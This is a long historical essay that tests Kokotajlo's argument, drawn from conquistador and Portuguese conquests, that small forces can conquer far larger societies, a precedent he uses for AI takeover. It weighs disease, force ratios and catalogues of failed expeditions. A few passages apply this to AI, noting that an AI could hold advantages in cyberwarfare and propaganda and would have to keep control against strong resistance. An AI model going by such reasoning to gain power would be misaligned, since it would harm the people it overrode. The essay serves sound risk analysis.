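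His claim that Afonso completed the plan by 1513 is too generous, since Afonso did not secure Hormuz until 1515 and never took Aden, the key to the Red Sea. He also describes the three conquests as "non-state entities conquering states", but Afonso held a royal commission and received orders, ships and soldiers from Lisbon every year. Stephens thinks the effort needed "the whole strength of the little kingdom". Portugal was still weak compared with the combined Indian Ocean states, but Afonso was less isolated than Cortés, who sailed in defiance of his superiors.

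### Were these only ports?

Barnett's main objection to using Afonso as a precedent was that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports, and that successful campaigns on that scale are common in history. Kokotajlo questioned whether this mattered, arguing that repeated victories over much larger forces show that numbers are a poor guide to who will win. He added that Malacca was a city-state with more people and a larger army than Afonso had.

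Malacca answers part of the objection, because its conquest brought down a government rather than only taking a remote harbour from a distant emperor. By one modern account, the sultanate covered the whole Malay Peninsula and much of northern Sumatra before 1511. Its ruler called up troops from several dependent territories. Afonso took the capital, the sultan fled, and the state broke up.

Portugal gained only the city, though, not the rest of the sultan's territory. Pahang and Kampar became independent, and the royal family founded new sultanates in Johor and Perak. The city had about 40,000 people by modern estimates (Afonso thought 100,000). Portugal held it, fighting its neighbours on and off, until the Dutch took it in 1641. In 1551, about 400 Portuguese soldiers and their Malay auxiliaries held out against 10,000 attackers.

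Goa fits Barnett's description better. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the mainland empires had used all their strength to try to recover the ports or had accepted them as minor losses. Bijapur did something in between. It sent large armies, but Yusuf had also offered Afonso any other port in his dominions if he would leave Goa. According to the Persian historian Ferishta, the sultanate's chief minister later agreed to let the Portuguese keep the island if they left the neighbouring districts alone.

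Afonso's enclaves lasted partly because powerful neighbouring rulers could tolerate a Portuguese city on the coast, though they could never have tolerated Portuguese rule over their whole kingdoms. The difference between a port and an empire does not matter much for whether a small force can defeat a larger one, but it matters a lot for AI takeover, which would have to hold even against those with the most reason to resist.

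### What the ships did

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that Afonso's plan was less reckless than it looks because it suited his technology. Indian Ocean winds blow one way for half the year and the other way for the rest, and local merchants planned their voyages around them. The commenter thought Portuguese ships, with triangular lateen sails, could sail against the wind while local fleets waited at one end of the ocean. He added that a single ship could carry about as much cargo as 4,000 horses could, so whoever controlled the sea could feed his own garrisons and starve the enemy's.

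The point about supply is stronger than the one about sails. Kokotajlo read that local shipbuilders had copied the lateen sail within 20 years, which would make it a short-lived advantage. The monsoon also constrained Afonso. In February 1511 he set out from Goa for the Red Sea, but he could not sail west and went to Malacca instead. He attacked the city partly because he suspected the sultan of stalling until the winds changed and stranded him.

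Portuguese warships still had advantages. Devereaux says that no other ships in the region could beat them, and that this allowed Portugal to force merchants to buy its licences. That is slightly overstated, because on the way to Malacca their cannonballs bounced off the hull of a large Javanese junk, which took them two days to wear down. Kokotajlo notes that Afonso fought many battles on land, so naval technology alone cannot explain his success.

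At Goa, Afonso's ships mainly helped him survive defeat. When 60,000 men retook the city, he could retreat to them, and enough reinforcements arrived by sea for him to try again within six months. A land army that lost a city to a force that size would probably have been destroyed. Kokotajlo treats Portugal's technological lead as small, which is fair as an average over everything an army used, but the lead was large at sea, and Afonso chose targets that ships could reach. An AI system might likewise be far ahead in a few areas, such as the cyberwarfare and propaganda on Kokotajlo's list, and level with people in others. Whether that counts as a modest advantage depends on how far it can avoid fighting where it is weak.

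### Babur at Panipat

The most striking conquest in India in these decades did not involve Europeans. In April 1526 Babur, a Central Asian prince who ruled Kabul, defeated Ibrahim Lodi, the sultan of Delhi, at Panipat in northern India. In his memoirs, Babur wrote that his own army numbered 12,000, including camp followers, and that Ibrahim had 100,000 men and about 1,000 elephants. That is a ratio of a little over eight to one, but victors tend to overcount the enemy, so the true ratio was probably lower.

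Babur tied hundreds of carts together to make a barrier, put cannon and matchlock men behind it, and sent mounted archers around the sides. Sultan Ibrahim's troops crowded together in front of the carts, and by midday the battle was over and Ibrahim was dead. Babur took Delhi and Agra within weeks. His gunners used methods from the Ottoman world that Ibrahim had nothing to match. This gave Babur a useful military advantage, but any wealthy ruler in the region could have bought it.

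Babur also had help from Ibrahim's enemies. The governor of Punjab, a member of the Lodi clan, invited him to intervene but later turned against him, and many nobles resented the sultan. Babur had raided the region for years and could draw men from his own kingdom.

Panipat shows that an outnumbered army could take the centre of an empire within months without an epidemic. It also weakens the idea that such conquests were an Iberian speciality, since Babur had neither European technology nor the experience the Portuguese had gained around Africa. But Babur was much less outnumbered than the Spanish were in Mexico, and his control was less secure than the speed of his conquest suggests. He had to fight another large army in 1527. Ten years after his death, an Afghan rival drove his son Humayun out of India, and the family did not return until 1555.

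### Plassey and the conquest of Bengal

During the 2020 dispute, Barnett pointed out that Europeans conquered India centuries after Afonso, once they had a large technological lead and sent "vast armadas". Kokotajlo replied that the armadas resulted from successful colonization, citing the Battle of Plassey.

In June 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 soldiers of the East India Company, a British trading company, against some 50,000 under Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal. About 2,100 of Clive's men were sepoys, Indian soldiers whom the Company trained and paid. Clive's army was outnumbered about 17 to one. Leaving out the sepoys would raise the ratio to more than 50 to one, but would exclude most of his army.

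Most of the nawab's army did not fight. Mir Jafar, one of his senior commanders, had secretly agreed to help the Company in return for the throne. He and other disaffected commanders held their troops back, and perhaps 12,000 men fought. A rainstorm soaked the nawab's gunpowder, while Clive's men kept theirs dry. A few dozen of the Company's men died, and Mir Jafar became nawab.

Kokotajlo guessed that the Company's technological advantage over the nawab was smaller than Cortés's over the Aztecs, and he was almost certainly right, because both sides at Plassey had muskets, cannon and cavalry. The Company had no disease advantage either. Fevers killed large numbers of Europeans in Bengal, and the admiral whose ships had carried Clive's expedition there died within two months of the battle.

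Plassey is good evidence that a small force can gain influence over a rich state of many millions through a conspiracy and one short battle. It fits Kokotajlo's picture of conquest as diplomacy better than anything Afonso did. But the Company did not yet govern Bengal after Plassey. It replaced Mir Jafar in 1760, quarrelled with his successor, and had to win a harder battle at Buxar in 1764, with about 7,000 men against perhaps 40,000. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

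That money paid for the later conquests. The Company defeated the southern kingdom of Mysore in 1799, the Marathas (the strongest power in central India) in 1818 and the Sikh state in Punjab in 1849. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000, most of it Indian. Kokotajlo was right that success paid for the large armies, and Barnett was right that those armies did most of the conquering. The whole conquest, starting with Plassey, took 92 years. By the end, the Company drew on the taxes and manpower of a large part of the subcontinent, so its force ratio at Plassey does little to explain how it beat the later states.

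### Sharman and the Europeans on the coast

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that people project nineteenth-century European dominance back onto earlier periods, and that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. His alternative explanation, according to the publisher's summary relayed in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, is that Europeans deferred to strong Asian and African states, benefited from disease in the Americas, and won control of the sea by default because the great land powers cared little about it.

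StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* draws a contrast from the book that matters for the selection argument. The Ottomans, Mughals, Safavids and Chinese were all building large territorial empires at this time, but Europeans did so only in the Americas, where disease contributed more than military skill. In Africa and Asia, they mostly gained small coastal footholds. If that is right, the same European countries, using similar soldiers and ships in each region, won large empires only where disease helped them.

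Deference was sometimes royal policy. In 1508 the king of Portugal told the first captain he sent to Malacca to do no harm, hide his anger at any offence and fight only if someone attacked or deceived him. Times Higher Education's review of *Empires of the Weak* agrees that European trading rights in Asia and Africa rested largely on local goodwill.

Sharman's account of the sea is less convincing for Afonso's years. Egypt sent a war fleet to India, which the Portuguese had to defeat in 1509. Afonso justified taking Goa in a letter to his king by saying that his enemies were preparing another fleet there. These rulers cared about the sea, at least for a time, and lost. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak* contrasts Sharman with an earlier book by Hoffman, who argues that constant competition drove European states to adapt gunpowder to warships, so that they could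 often dictate terms to the great Asian powers. This naval superiority explains why Europeans held many ports but little of the land behind them.

In a review headed *Empires of the Weak*, Gordon highlights Sharman's contrast between Asian land empires, which lasted for centuries, and European maritime empires, which lasted for decades, especially under state direction. Small holdings could last much longer, though. Portuguese Malacca lasted 130 years, and Goa remained Portuguese until 1961.

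The contrast between America and Asia doesn't isolate the effect of disease, however, because Europeans also had a military advantage in America that they lacked in Asia. Mexicans and Peruvians had no steel, horses or guns, while the people of Goa and Malacca had all three. Either difference could explain why Europeans stopped at the coast in Asia. Separating the two effects requires a place where the defenders shared Old World diseases but had weaker weapons than the Europeans, and Barnett thought he had found one in Africa.

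### Tropical Africa

Barnett argued that many African societies were no more technologically advanced than the Aztecs and Incas, yet Europeans could not conquer them until the late nineteenth century. He thought this was because Africans were already immune to the diseases that had devastated the Americas. He added that historians often credit the eventual conquest partly to quinine, which prevents and treats malaria.

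Kokotajlo answered that the African case helps his argument if disease kept Europeans out, because Africa was then not a fair test of their technology and experience. If Europeans had stayed healthy there and still failed for ordinary military and political reasons, those advantages would have proved too weak, and the European victories in the Americas would look like flukes.

The two men disagree here mainly about what to conclude. Both accept that disease mattered, and the evidence for that is strong. In the 1820s and 1830s, close to half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year. Fever killed more than a quarter of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger in 1841. In 1854 another British crew went up the same river taking quinine daily, and none of them died of fever. An invading force of 500 that expects to lose half its men every year can't rely on gaining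 allies over time.

Disease killed soldiers, and across much of Africa's forest and wet savannah an infection carried by tsetse flies also killed horses. A commander there would have lost the animals that Kokotajlo, after reading Prescott, ranked as the Spaniards' most useful technology.

But Barnett's comparison is flawed, because most African societies had iron weapons, which the Aztecs and Incas lacked, and some savannah states had strong cavalry. West African rulers also bought many muskets from European traders. StrategyPage says that both disease and the military and political ability of local peoples kept Europeans on the coast, which is probably closer to the truth than either man's version. Kokotajlo's argument needs to leave out this kind of resistance, which was part of what stopped Europeans.

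Quinine only loosely explains when Europeans conquered Africa. Chemists isolated it in 1820 and the Niger voyage showed its value in 1854, but European states still ruled only about a tenth of Africa in 1870. By 1914 they ruled about nine-tenths. By then they also had breech-loading rifles, machine guns, railways and better river steamers, so the effect of quinine is hard to separate from that of a huge increase in firepower. Tropical campaigns also remained dangerous even with quinine. The French army that conquered Madagascar in 1895 lost a few dozen men in combat and several thousand to disease, mostly malaria. Most soldiers who fought for European powers on the mainland were Africans, who coped with the local diseases better than Europeans did.

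Kokotajlo is right on the narrow point that Africa before quinine is poor evidence that technology and experience are useless, because fever also hindered the attackers. This removes a possible counterexample but does not add a supporting case. The conquests that followed do not provide one either, since by then the gap in weapons was enormous. Barnett himself noted that quinine was a product of industrial technology.

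The evidence favours Barnett on how much disease can change the outcome of an invasion. If fevers could hold off Europeans with ships, guns and long experience of conquest, the balance of disease mattered about as much as those advantages combined. In the earlier model of expeditions, if disease divides the attackers' strength by ten, their chance of winning when outnumbered 100 to one falls from 50 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Barnett's inference from Africa to Mexico still needs care, because malaria in Africa killed the invaders, while smallpox in Mexico killed native warriors on both sides.

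### Force ratios and speed without epidemics

The table lists the campaigns without a disease advantage alongside Cortés's. Goa appears twice because Afonso lost it to one army and won it from another.

| Campaign | Attackers | Defenders on paper | Force ratio | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goa, spring 1510 | 1,000 Portuguese, 200 local troops | 60,000 | 60 to 1 without local troops, 50 to 1 with them | the city, for under three months |
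| Goa, November 1510 | 1,700 Portuguese and an unknown number of allies | 4,000 | 2.4 to 1 without allies | the city, secure after two more years |
| Malacca, 1511 | 700 to 1,500 Portuguese, 300 to 800 allies | 20,000 | 13 to 29 to 1 without allies, 9 to 20 to 1 with them | the city, after three weeks of fighting |
| Panipat, 1526 | 12,000 | up to 100,000 | 8 to 1 | Delhi and Agra, within weeks |
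| Plassey, 1757 | 3,000, mostly sepoys | 50,000 | 17 to 1 with sepoys | a friendly ruler at once, Bengal's taxes after eight years |
| Mexico, 1519 to 1521 | 500 Spaniards | 80,000 to 300,000 | 160 to 600 to 1 without allies | the Aztec capital, after a little over two years |

Small forces have beaten long odds without the help of disease, as at Malacca. But the lowest ratio for Mexico is more than five times the highest for Malacca, and the one time Afonso faced odds of 60 to one, he had to flee. Kokotajlo guesses from the Spaniards' equipment that they could beat a force about ten times their size, which is close to what the attackers managed at Panipat and Malacca. Smallpox doesn't explain all of the gap between Malacca and Mexico, because steel and horses explain some of it.

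None of the attackers without a disease advantage started with a few hundred men and conquered a country of millions within a few years. Afonso won quickly with a small force, but he captured only cities. Babur took the core of an empire in months, but he had an army of thousands and already ruled a kingdom. The East India Company started with a fairly small force and eventually ruled more people than Cortés did, but this took most of a century.

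Cortés's campaign before smallpox looks similar to Afonso's first attempt at Goa, since both men entered a great city without a battle and lost it within months. Both then returned with more soldiers and won. Afonso's extra men came mostly from Portugal, and the main enemy army had left by then, whereas Cortés found most of his extra men in Mexico after the epidemic.

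## Failed expeditions and counts of conquests

In his 2020 post, Kokotajlo replied to the charge of cherry-picking partly by arguing that there were few failures to leave out, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to conquer. A reader then reminded him of Juan Ponce de León, who died in 1521 after trying to found a colony in Florida. Kokotajlo guessed that for every Spanish success there had been one or two failures by expeditions of similar size. But he added that the two strongest American empires had both fallen at the first attempt, so in a sense the success rate against them was two out of two. The reader thought that only a careful catalogue of every armed expedition to the New World could settle the matter.

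Counting two successes in two attempts is generous. Cortés took Tenochtitlan for good only on his second try, after the Aztecs had driven him out. Pizarro had already sailed down the Pacific coast with about 80 men in 1524 and about 160 in 1526, and turned back both times. Those voyages were hardly attacks on the Inca empire, so it is reasonable not to count them as defeats, but by the same standard other men's abortive voyages should not count either. The Portuguese also failed more often in the Indian Ocean than Kokotajlo suggests. Besides the early reverses at Hormuz and Goa, the marshal of Portugal died in a botched attack on Calicut in January 1510, and Afonso's ladders broke under his men when they tried to storm Aden in 1513.

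At his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He also recalled reading somewhere that India had been conquered 19 times in 21 attempts, "or something like that". He gave no source for the figure, and even if it is right, it would be little evidence about small forces, since most invaders of India brought large armies.

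### A first catalogue

The table below begins the catalogue with 17 places that outsiders tried to conquer or settle by force between 1507 and 1765. It includes the conquests already described and the best-known failures from the same centuries. The figures for starting forces leave out allies who joined later.

| Leader and dates | Target | Starting force | Epidemic among defenders | Disease among attackers | Outcome |
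|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afonso, 1507–15 | Hormuz | about 500 Portuguese | none recorded | minor | left in 1508, won in 1515 |
| Afonso, 1510 | Goa | 1,000 Portuguese, 200 local troops | none recorded | minor | driven out in May, won in November |
| Afonso, 1511 | Malacca | 700 to 1,500 Portuguese, 300 to 800 allies | none recorded | minor | won |
| Cortés, 1519–21 | Aztec empire | about 500 Spaniards | smallpox from 1520 | minor | driven out in 1520, won in 1521 |
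| Ponce de León, 1521 | south-west Florida | about 200 Spaniards | none recorded | none recorded | failed |
| Babur, 1526 | Delhi sultanate | 12,000 | none recorded | none recorded | won |
| Ayllón, 1526 | coast of Georgia or South Carolina | about 600 colonists | none recorded | severe | failed |
| Montejo and his son, 1527–46 | Yucatán | about 400 Spaniards | smallpox, some years earlier | severe at first | failed twice, then won |
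| Narváez, 1528 | northern Florida | about 400 Spaniards | none until the expedition had collapsed | severe | failed |
| Pizarro, 1532 onwards | Inca empire | 168 Spaniards | yes, cause disputed | an outbreak on the coast in 1531 | won |
| Jiménez de Quesada, 1536–38 | Muisca of highland Colombia | about 800 Spaniards, under 200 of whom arrived | none recorded until 1558 | severe on the march | won |
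| De Soto, 1539–43 | south-eastern North America | more than 600 Spaniards | reported in one chiefdom | some, including de Soto | failed |
| Coronado, 1540–42 | New Mexico and Kansas | about 350 Spaniards, more than 1,000 Mexican allies | none recorded | minor | failed |
| Valdivia and successors, from 1540 | Chile, including the Mapuche south | about 150 Spaniards, 1,000 Andean auxiliaries | typhus or smallpox from the 1550s | minor | won the north, lost the south |
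| Barreto and Homem, 1571–75 | Mutapa, in southern Africa | about 1,000 Portuguese | none recorded | severe | failed |
| Lopes de Sousa, 1594 | Kandy, in the interior of Ceylon | about 1,000 Portuguese, thousands of Sinhalese | none recorded | minor | failed |
| Clive, 1757–65 | Bengal | 3,000, mostly sepoys | none recorded | severe | won |

The attackers won nine of the 17 targets and failed at the other eight, or slightly less than one failure per success. The table codes Chile as a failure because the Mapuche in the south kept their independence for three centuries. The attackers also failed once at Hormuz, once at Goa, once in Mexico and twice in Yucatán before they won there. Counting those five reverses separately gives 13 failures and nine successes, or about 1.4 failures per success.

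Kokotajlo's guess covered only the Spaniards in the Americas. For them, the table lists four successes and six failures, or nine failures if the earlier reverses are included, which gives between 1.5 and 2.3 failures per success. His guess holds up fairly well for expeditions famous enough to have left chronicles. Counting small parties that disappeared without a chronicler would raise the ratio, though many of them were much smaller than Cortés's.

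None of these figures is an estimate of how often small forces win. Adding the dozens of Spanish expeditions to Central America, Venezuela and the Amazon would change the rate. An entry of "None recorded" is also weak evidence that nothing happened, especially in North America, where nobody was writing down events in the villages before Europeans arrived.

### How the expeditions failed

Some of the failures match Kokotajlo's description of men who wandered about and starved. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a Spanish judge from Hispaniola, lost his largest supply ship on arrival and died within months. Hunger, cold and sickness killed most of his colonists. The rest fought among themselves and with their neighbours, and about 150 got home. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico in 1520, marched 300 men away from his ships and never saw them again. His men built boats and were wrecked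 on the coast of Texas, where a bowel disease killed about half of the local people who had taken them in. By then the Spaniards were dying of hunger and could not take advantage of this. Four of the men who had marched inland reached Mexico eight years later.

Francisco Vázquez de Coronado stormed a Zuni town and put down a revolt along the Rio Grande, but he found no gold and went home. His expedition's failure does not show that the Pueblo peoples could have resisted a conqueror who wanted to stay. Spaniards returned to New Mexico with settlers in 1598.

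In other places the defenders won. Calusa archers in Florida mortally wounded Ponce de León soon after he landed. In Chile, Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south against the Mapuche in 1550. In 1553 the Mapuche killed him and everyone with him. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's groom and knew how the Spaniards used their horses. The Mapuche took up horses too, killed another governor in 1598, and by 1604 had destroyed every Spanish town in the south except those on the region's edge. The Spanish crown recognized their frontier in 1641.

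The Portuguese did no better in the interior of Ceylon. In 1594 they marched on the kingdom of Kandy with a princess whom they meant to put on the throne. On the way they killed their most important Sinhalese ally, apparently because of a letter the enemy had forged. His soldiers deserted, and the Kandyans killed or captured nearly all the Portuguese. The defenders were more successful at diplomacy here, although Kokotajlo expected the invaders to have the advantage in it. Portugal lost another army to Kandy in 1630 and a third in 1638.

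Disease defeated the Portuguese invasion of Mutapa. Francisco Barreto led his men up the Zambezi, where they beat much larger African forces. Meanwhile, fever killed soldiers and tsetse flies infected the horses. The Portuguese blamed poison and massacred Muslim traders. Barreto died in 1573, and his successor, Vasco Homem, reached some of the gold workings, found them poor and withdrew.

Most of these leaders had at least as much to work with as the famous winners. De Soto, Ayllón and Narváez each brought at least twice as many men as Pizarro, and de Soto started with more than Cortés. De Soto's case is the most instructive because he had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca and paid for his army with his share of the Inca treasure. He used the method he had learned in Peru, seizing one chief after another and making their people supply food and porters, which fed his army for three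 years. But in October 1540 a captive chief, Tascalusa, led him into an ambush at the town of Mabila, where the Spaniards killed perhaps 2,500 people and lost much of their equipment. De Soto died of a fever in 1542, and about half of his men escaped to Mexico.

Kokotajlo attributed the conquistadors' success to equipment combined with practised cunning. De Soto had both and still failed, so the combination was not enough everywhere. He lacked an empire whose ruler he could hold captive and whose officials and tribute he could take over. A reader made a similar point to Kokotajlo about the Maya, who were already divided into many small states and gave the Spaniards more trouble than the Aztecs did.

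The catalogue fits this idea better than any simple explanation based on disease. Ten of the targets were kingdoms, empires or cities with an established ruler, and the attackers took all of them except Mutapa and Kandy. The other seven were regions without a central government, and the attackers took only Yucatán, after three campaigns over 19 years. Even then, one Maya kingdom in the forests to the south held out until 1697. The classification is debatable, since the Calusa had a powerful chief and the Muisca had two main rulers. The idea also comes partly from looking at these same cases, so they cannot test it properly. The pattern may partly reflect a difference in motive, because places without a central government often lacked the stores of gold and regular taxes that made a conqueror want to stay.

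### Did invaders fail in epidemic-struck lands too?

If disease were sufficient for conquest, invaders should have won wherever an epidemic had weakened the defenders and spared them. They did not.

Yucatán is the clearest case. Smallpox had reached the Maya some years before Francisco de Montejo landed in 1527, and his family had Spanish weapons and horses, but his first two campaigns failed. The first failed as his men fell ill and the towns turned against him. The second collapsed in the 1530s, partly because his soldiers heard about the gold in Peru and left. His son won the third with help from Maya allies and warriors from central Mexico.

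In Chile, a disease that was probably typhus killed many Mapuche in the years after Valdivia's death, and smallpox followed in the 1560s. Epidemics among a scattered people during a long war are different from one that kills an emperor a few months before a siege of his capital, but these were still a serious disadvantage. The Mapuche nonetheless drove the Spaniards out a generation later.

De Soto's case is more doubtful. His chroniclers described empty towns near Cofitachequi, a chiefdom in present-day South Carolina, and wrote that a pestilence had struck two years earlier. Historians disagree about whether this was an Old World disease and how far it spread.

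How often the attackers won with and without an epidemic depends on decisions like these.

| Way of counting | Won where an epidemic struck | Won elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 targets as coded above | 3 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Every separate attempt | 3 of 7 | 6 of 15 |
| Ignoring the epidemics in Chile and de Soto's region | 3 of 3 | 6 of 14 |
| Treating the Peruvian epidemic as a local infection | 2 of 4 | 7 of 13 |

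Taken at face value, the first two rows suggest that epidemics hardly mattered, since the success rates are close, at about 60 and 50 per cent by target and 43 and 40 per cent by attempt. The third row suggests that epidemics guaranteed success. There are so few cases that moving two from one column to the other reverses the conclusion.

The comparison is also biased against disease as an explanation. The attackers faced far longer odds in Mexico and Peru than in Goa or Delhi, so an equal rate of success could mean that the epidemics made up for the difference. However the conquests are counted, Montejo failed twice after smallpox. An epidemic therefore did not guarantee victory to the next small force that arrived, and Barnett's account of the Spanish victories needs the Spaniards' other advantages as well. This does not refute Barnett, who argued that disease was the main cause of the American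 conquests but did not claim that it was enough by itself.

### Are the epidemics bunched at the longest odds?

The selection argument rests on the claim that disease helped a disproportionate share of the most lopsided conquests. Mexico and Peru have the highest force ratios, not counting local allies, among the seven wins in the catalogue before the Muisca and Yucatán are added. The ratio was between 160 and 600 to one in Mexico. In Peru, estimates of Atahualpa's army near Cajamarca run from about 40,000 to 80,000, or between 240 and 480 to one against Pizarro's 168 men. The highest known ratio among the others is 29 to one, at Malacca. Nobody recorded the size of the garrison at Hormuz in 1515, but Afonso had about 1,500 Portuguese, and a ratio of 100 to one would have required more defenders than the island had people.

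On the usual account, Mexico and Peru are also the only two of the seven wins that an epidemic aided. If epidemics had nothing to do with force ratios, the two epidemic-aided wins would also be the two most lopsided about 5 per cent of the time (1 in 21). This is fragile support for the selection argument.

Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada set out from the Caribbean coast of Colombia in 1536 and lost most of his men to hunger, disease and attacks on the way up the Magdalena River. Fewer than 200 reached the highlands, where they seized the wealth of the Muisca rulers within about a year. Spanish chroniclers wrote that the southern ruler had tens of thousands of warriors, and even 20,000 would have outnumbered the Spaniards by more than 100 to one. The first recorded epidemic in the highlands came 20 years later. Adding Quesada brings the count to eight wins. Three were against odds of more than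 100 to one, and epidemics aided two of those three. Both epidemic-aided wins would fall in the top three by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

Quesada's conquest may be the counterexample that both Kokotajlo and Barnett needed to look at, because his very small force quickly took over a large and wealthy society without any known help from disease. The evidence is not strong enough to be sure. Smallpox had been on the Caribbean coast since about 1520, and an unrecorded outbreak could have reached the highlands along the trade routes. The chroniclers also had reason to exaggerate the size of the armies their countrymen had beaten.

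Other coding choices matter as much. Yucatán has no agreed force ratio, because Montejo's family fought its provinces separately. If it is coded as a low-ratio win, the list has nine wins, three of them epidemic-aided, and a pattern at least as strong as the observed one would arise by chance 23 per cent of the time. If the Incas died of a local infection that gave the Spaniards no special advantage, Mexico is the only epidemic-aided win among the eight with known ratios, and it would rank in the top three by chance 38 per cent of the time. If local allies count as attackers, Mexico falls from the top of the list to near the bottom, because Cortés's coalition was roughly as large as the Aztec army by 1521.

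The conquest of Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, would also weaken the pattern. Kokotajlo mentioned the islands as a place where the Spanish gained experience. Alonso de Lugo lost most of an army to the Guanches, the people of Tenerife, in 1494. An epidemic then struck the islanders, and he came back and finished the conquest by 1496. The epidemic clearly seems to have helped him, but the odds were only a few to one. A search for dramatic cases misses epidemics in conquests with less dramatic odds, where nobody had a reason to look for them.

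These percentages also treat the conquests as independent events, although Pizarro and de Soto learned from earlier campaigns and Quesada was following reports of Peru's wealth. The catalogue is thus consistent with the first step of the selection argument but far too small to establish it. A proper test would need force ratios and disease records for a hundred or more expeditions, coded by people who did not know which results would support which side of the argument.

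### Counts of lopsided wars

Political scientists have counted lopsided wars on a much larger scale, for other purposes. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) collected 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halving the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. Most of the wars came from Correlates of War, a standard database of wars since 1816, which generally leaves out conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year.

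This threshold is lower than it sounds because the measure multiplies population by number of soldiers. A country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers scores about ten to one, or five to one after the halving. The United States scores 49 to one against North Vietnam, though it had only about ten times as many people and ten times as many soldiers.

The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars. In his later book *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft extended the list to 200 wars and found that the stronger side won 71.5 per cent. Its share fell from 88.2 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 79.5 per cent in the second half, then to 65.1 per cent in 1900–49 and 48.8 per cent in 1950–99. Any single rate for how often the weaker side wins therefore depends on the period chosen, and can range from 12 to 51 per cent.

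Arreguín-Toft explains the outcomes by the strategies each side used. When both sides fought in the same way, for instance with conventional armies, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the time. When one side fought conventionally and the other avoided battle or targeted civilians, the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time. Wars in which the strategies differed in this way also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7.

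These results show that the side with less power often wins, but they give little support to Kokotajlo, because the weaker side was usually defending its own country, and outlasting an invader is very different from conquering one. Only 11 of the 197 wars began with an attack by the weaker side, and Arreguín-Toft notes that weak attackers mostly had limited aims, as Egypt did against Israel in 1973. He also coded stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong, so the Korean War counts as a weak-side victory. If anything, the growing success of weak defenders is evidence against small-force conquest, since it suggests that controlling a foreign population has become harder.

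The measure of power also hides small-force conquests, because it compares whole states and not the forces they sent. In 1893 about 700 men of the British South Africa Company, with machine guns and some African allies, brought down the Ndebele kingdom, in what is now Zimbabwe. The defenders had many thousands of warriors, but the list records a win for the strong side because Britain was strong. Arreguín-Toft also left out wars in which the balance of forces became much more equal between start and finish. That rule would exclude Cortés, whose few hundred men became part of an army of about 100,000 or more.

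The published list records who won each war and how the two sides' strategies matched, but not disease. That matters even for wars like the one against the Ndebele, where smallpox reportedly kept several thousand warriors out of the fighting. A researcher could add a column for epidemics, but most of these wars came after the great epidemics of first contact.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, counted a narrower set of wars, those in which a non-state group used guerrilla tactics against whoever governed the territory. They found 286 between 1800 and 2005 by combining four databases with military encyclopedias. Each war had at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side. They coded the result as a win for the government if the rebels gained no concessions, a draw if they gained some, and a loss if they gained nearly everything.

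Before the First World War, great powers won 81 per cent of these wars and other governments won 80 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 40 and 33 per cent. Lyall and Wilson blame mechanization, arguing that earlier armies got to know local people by taking food from the countryside, while armies in vehicles carry their own supplies and learn little about who the rebels are. They also found that governments did worse when they were foreign occupiers or when the rebels had outside support. They tested other explanations, including power, type of government and terrain, and do not mention disease in their summary of the results.

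Lyall and Wilson's figures bear on what happens after a conquest. In nineteenth-century insurgencies the government was often a colonial power, and it usually put the revolt down, as the Spaniards had put down Manco Inca's. A conqueror who got through the first few years could therefore expect to stay for a long time. Lyall and Wilson admit, however, that their 105 cases from before 1900 are surely an undercount, particularly of groups that the state destroyed entirely. Those missing cases are government victories, so the true nineteenth-century rate was probably higher than 80 per cent. Leaving out these failed revolts makes resistance look more successful than it was.

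### What a list of wars leaves out

All these counts include only wars that happened. Attackers choose their moment, and a weak state rarely attacks a strong one unless it sees an unusual opening. The weak attackers in a list of wars therefore tend to be the ones with the best chances, and they succeed more often than a randomly chosen weak state would if it attacked. The expeditions in the catalogue have the same problem. Afonso attacked Goa again when the sultan's main army had left, and the many rulers and merchants who considered invading a rich neighbour and decided against it left no record.

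The counts also leave out conquests that involved little fighting. Afonso took control of Hormuz in 1515 through negotiation and a murder. Plassey decided who ruled Bengal, with perhaps 500 casualties on the nawab's side and a few dozen deaths on Clive's. Neither would meet a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Cajamarca would fail the rule that each side must suffer 100 casualties, because the Spaniards had almost none. So the biggest databases would miss several of the victories that small forces won with the fewest losses.

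A threshold of 1,000 battle deaths would also exclude Ponce de León's landing, Ayllón's colony and Narváez's march. All three involved far fewer, because hunger and disease caused most of the deaths or the attackers gave up early. Coronado's expedition probably falls short too. The threshold would thus remove half of the catalogue's eight failures, for a reason connected with how they failed.

One way around the problem is to start with a set of places and ask what happened to each, whether or not anybody fought there. Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein (2012), in *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, examined which of 111 countries, holding 95 per cent of the world's population outside Europe, were colonized by western European powers, and when. Their main predictors were how long each country had had agriculture and organized states, its level of technology in 1500, its distance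 from Europe, its latitude and its disease environment. Together these explained more than half of the variation in whether a country became a colony and almost half in when.

Countries that were more advanced in 1500 were less likely to become colonies, and those that did become colonies did so later. Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman confirmed this with several other measures of early development in *Who was colonized and when?* (2016). Distance, latitude and disease also helped to predict colonization, but their effects depended more on which countries were in the sample.

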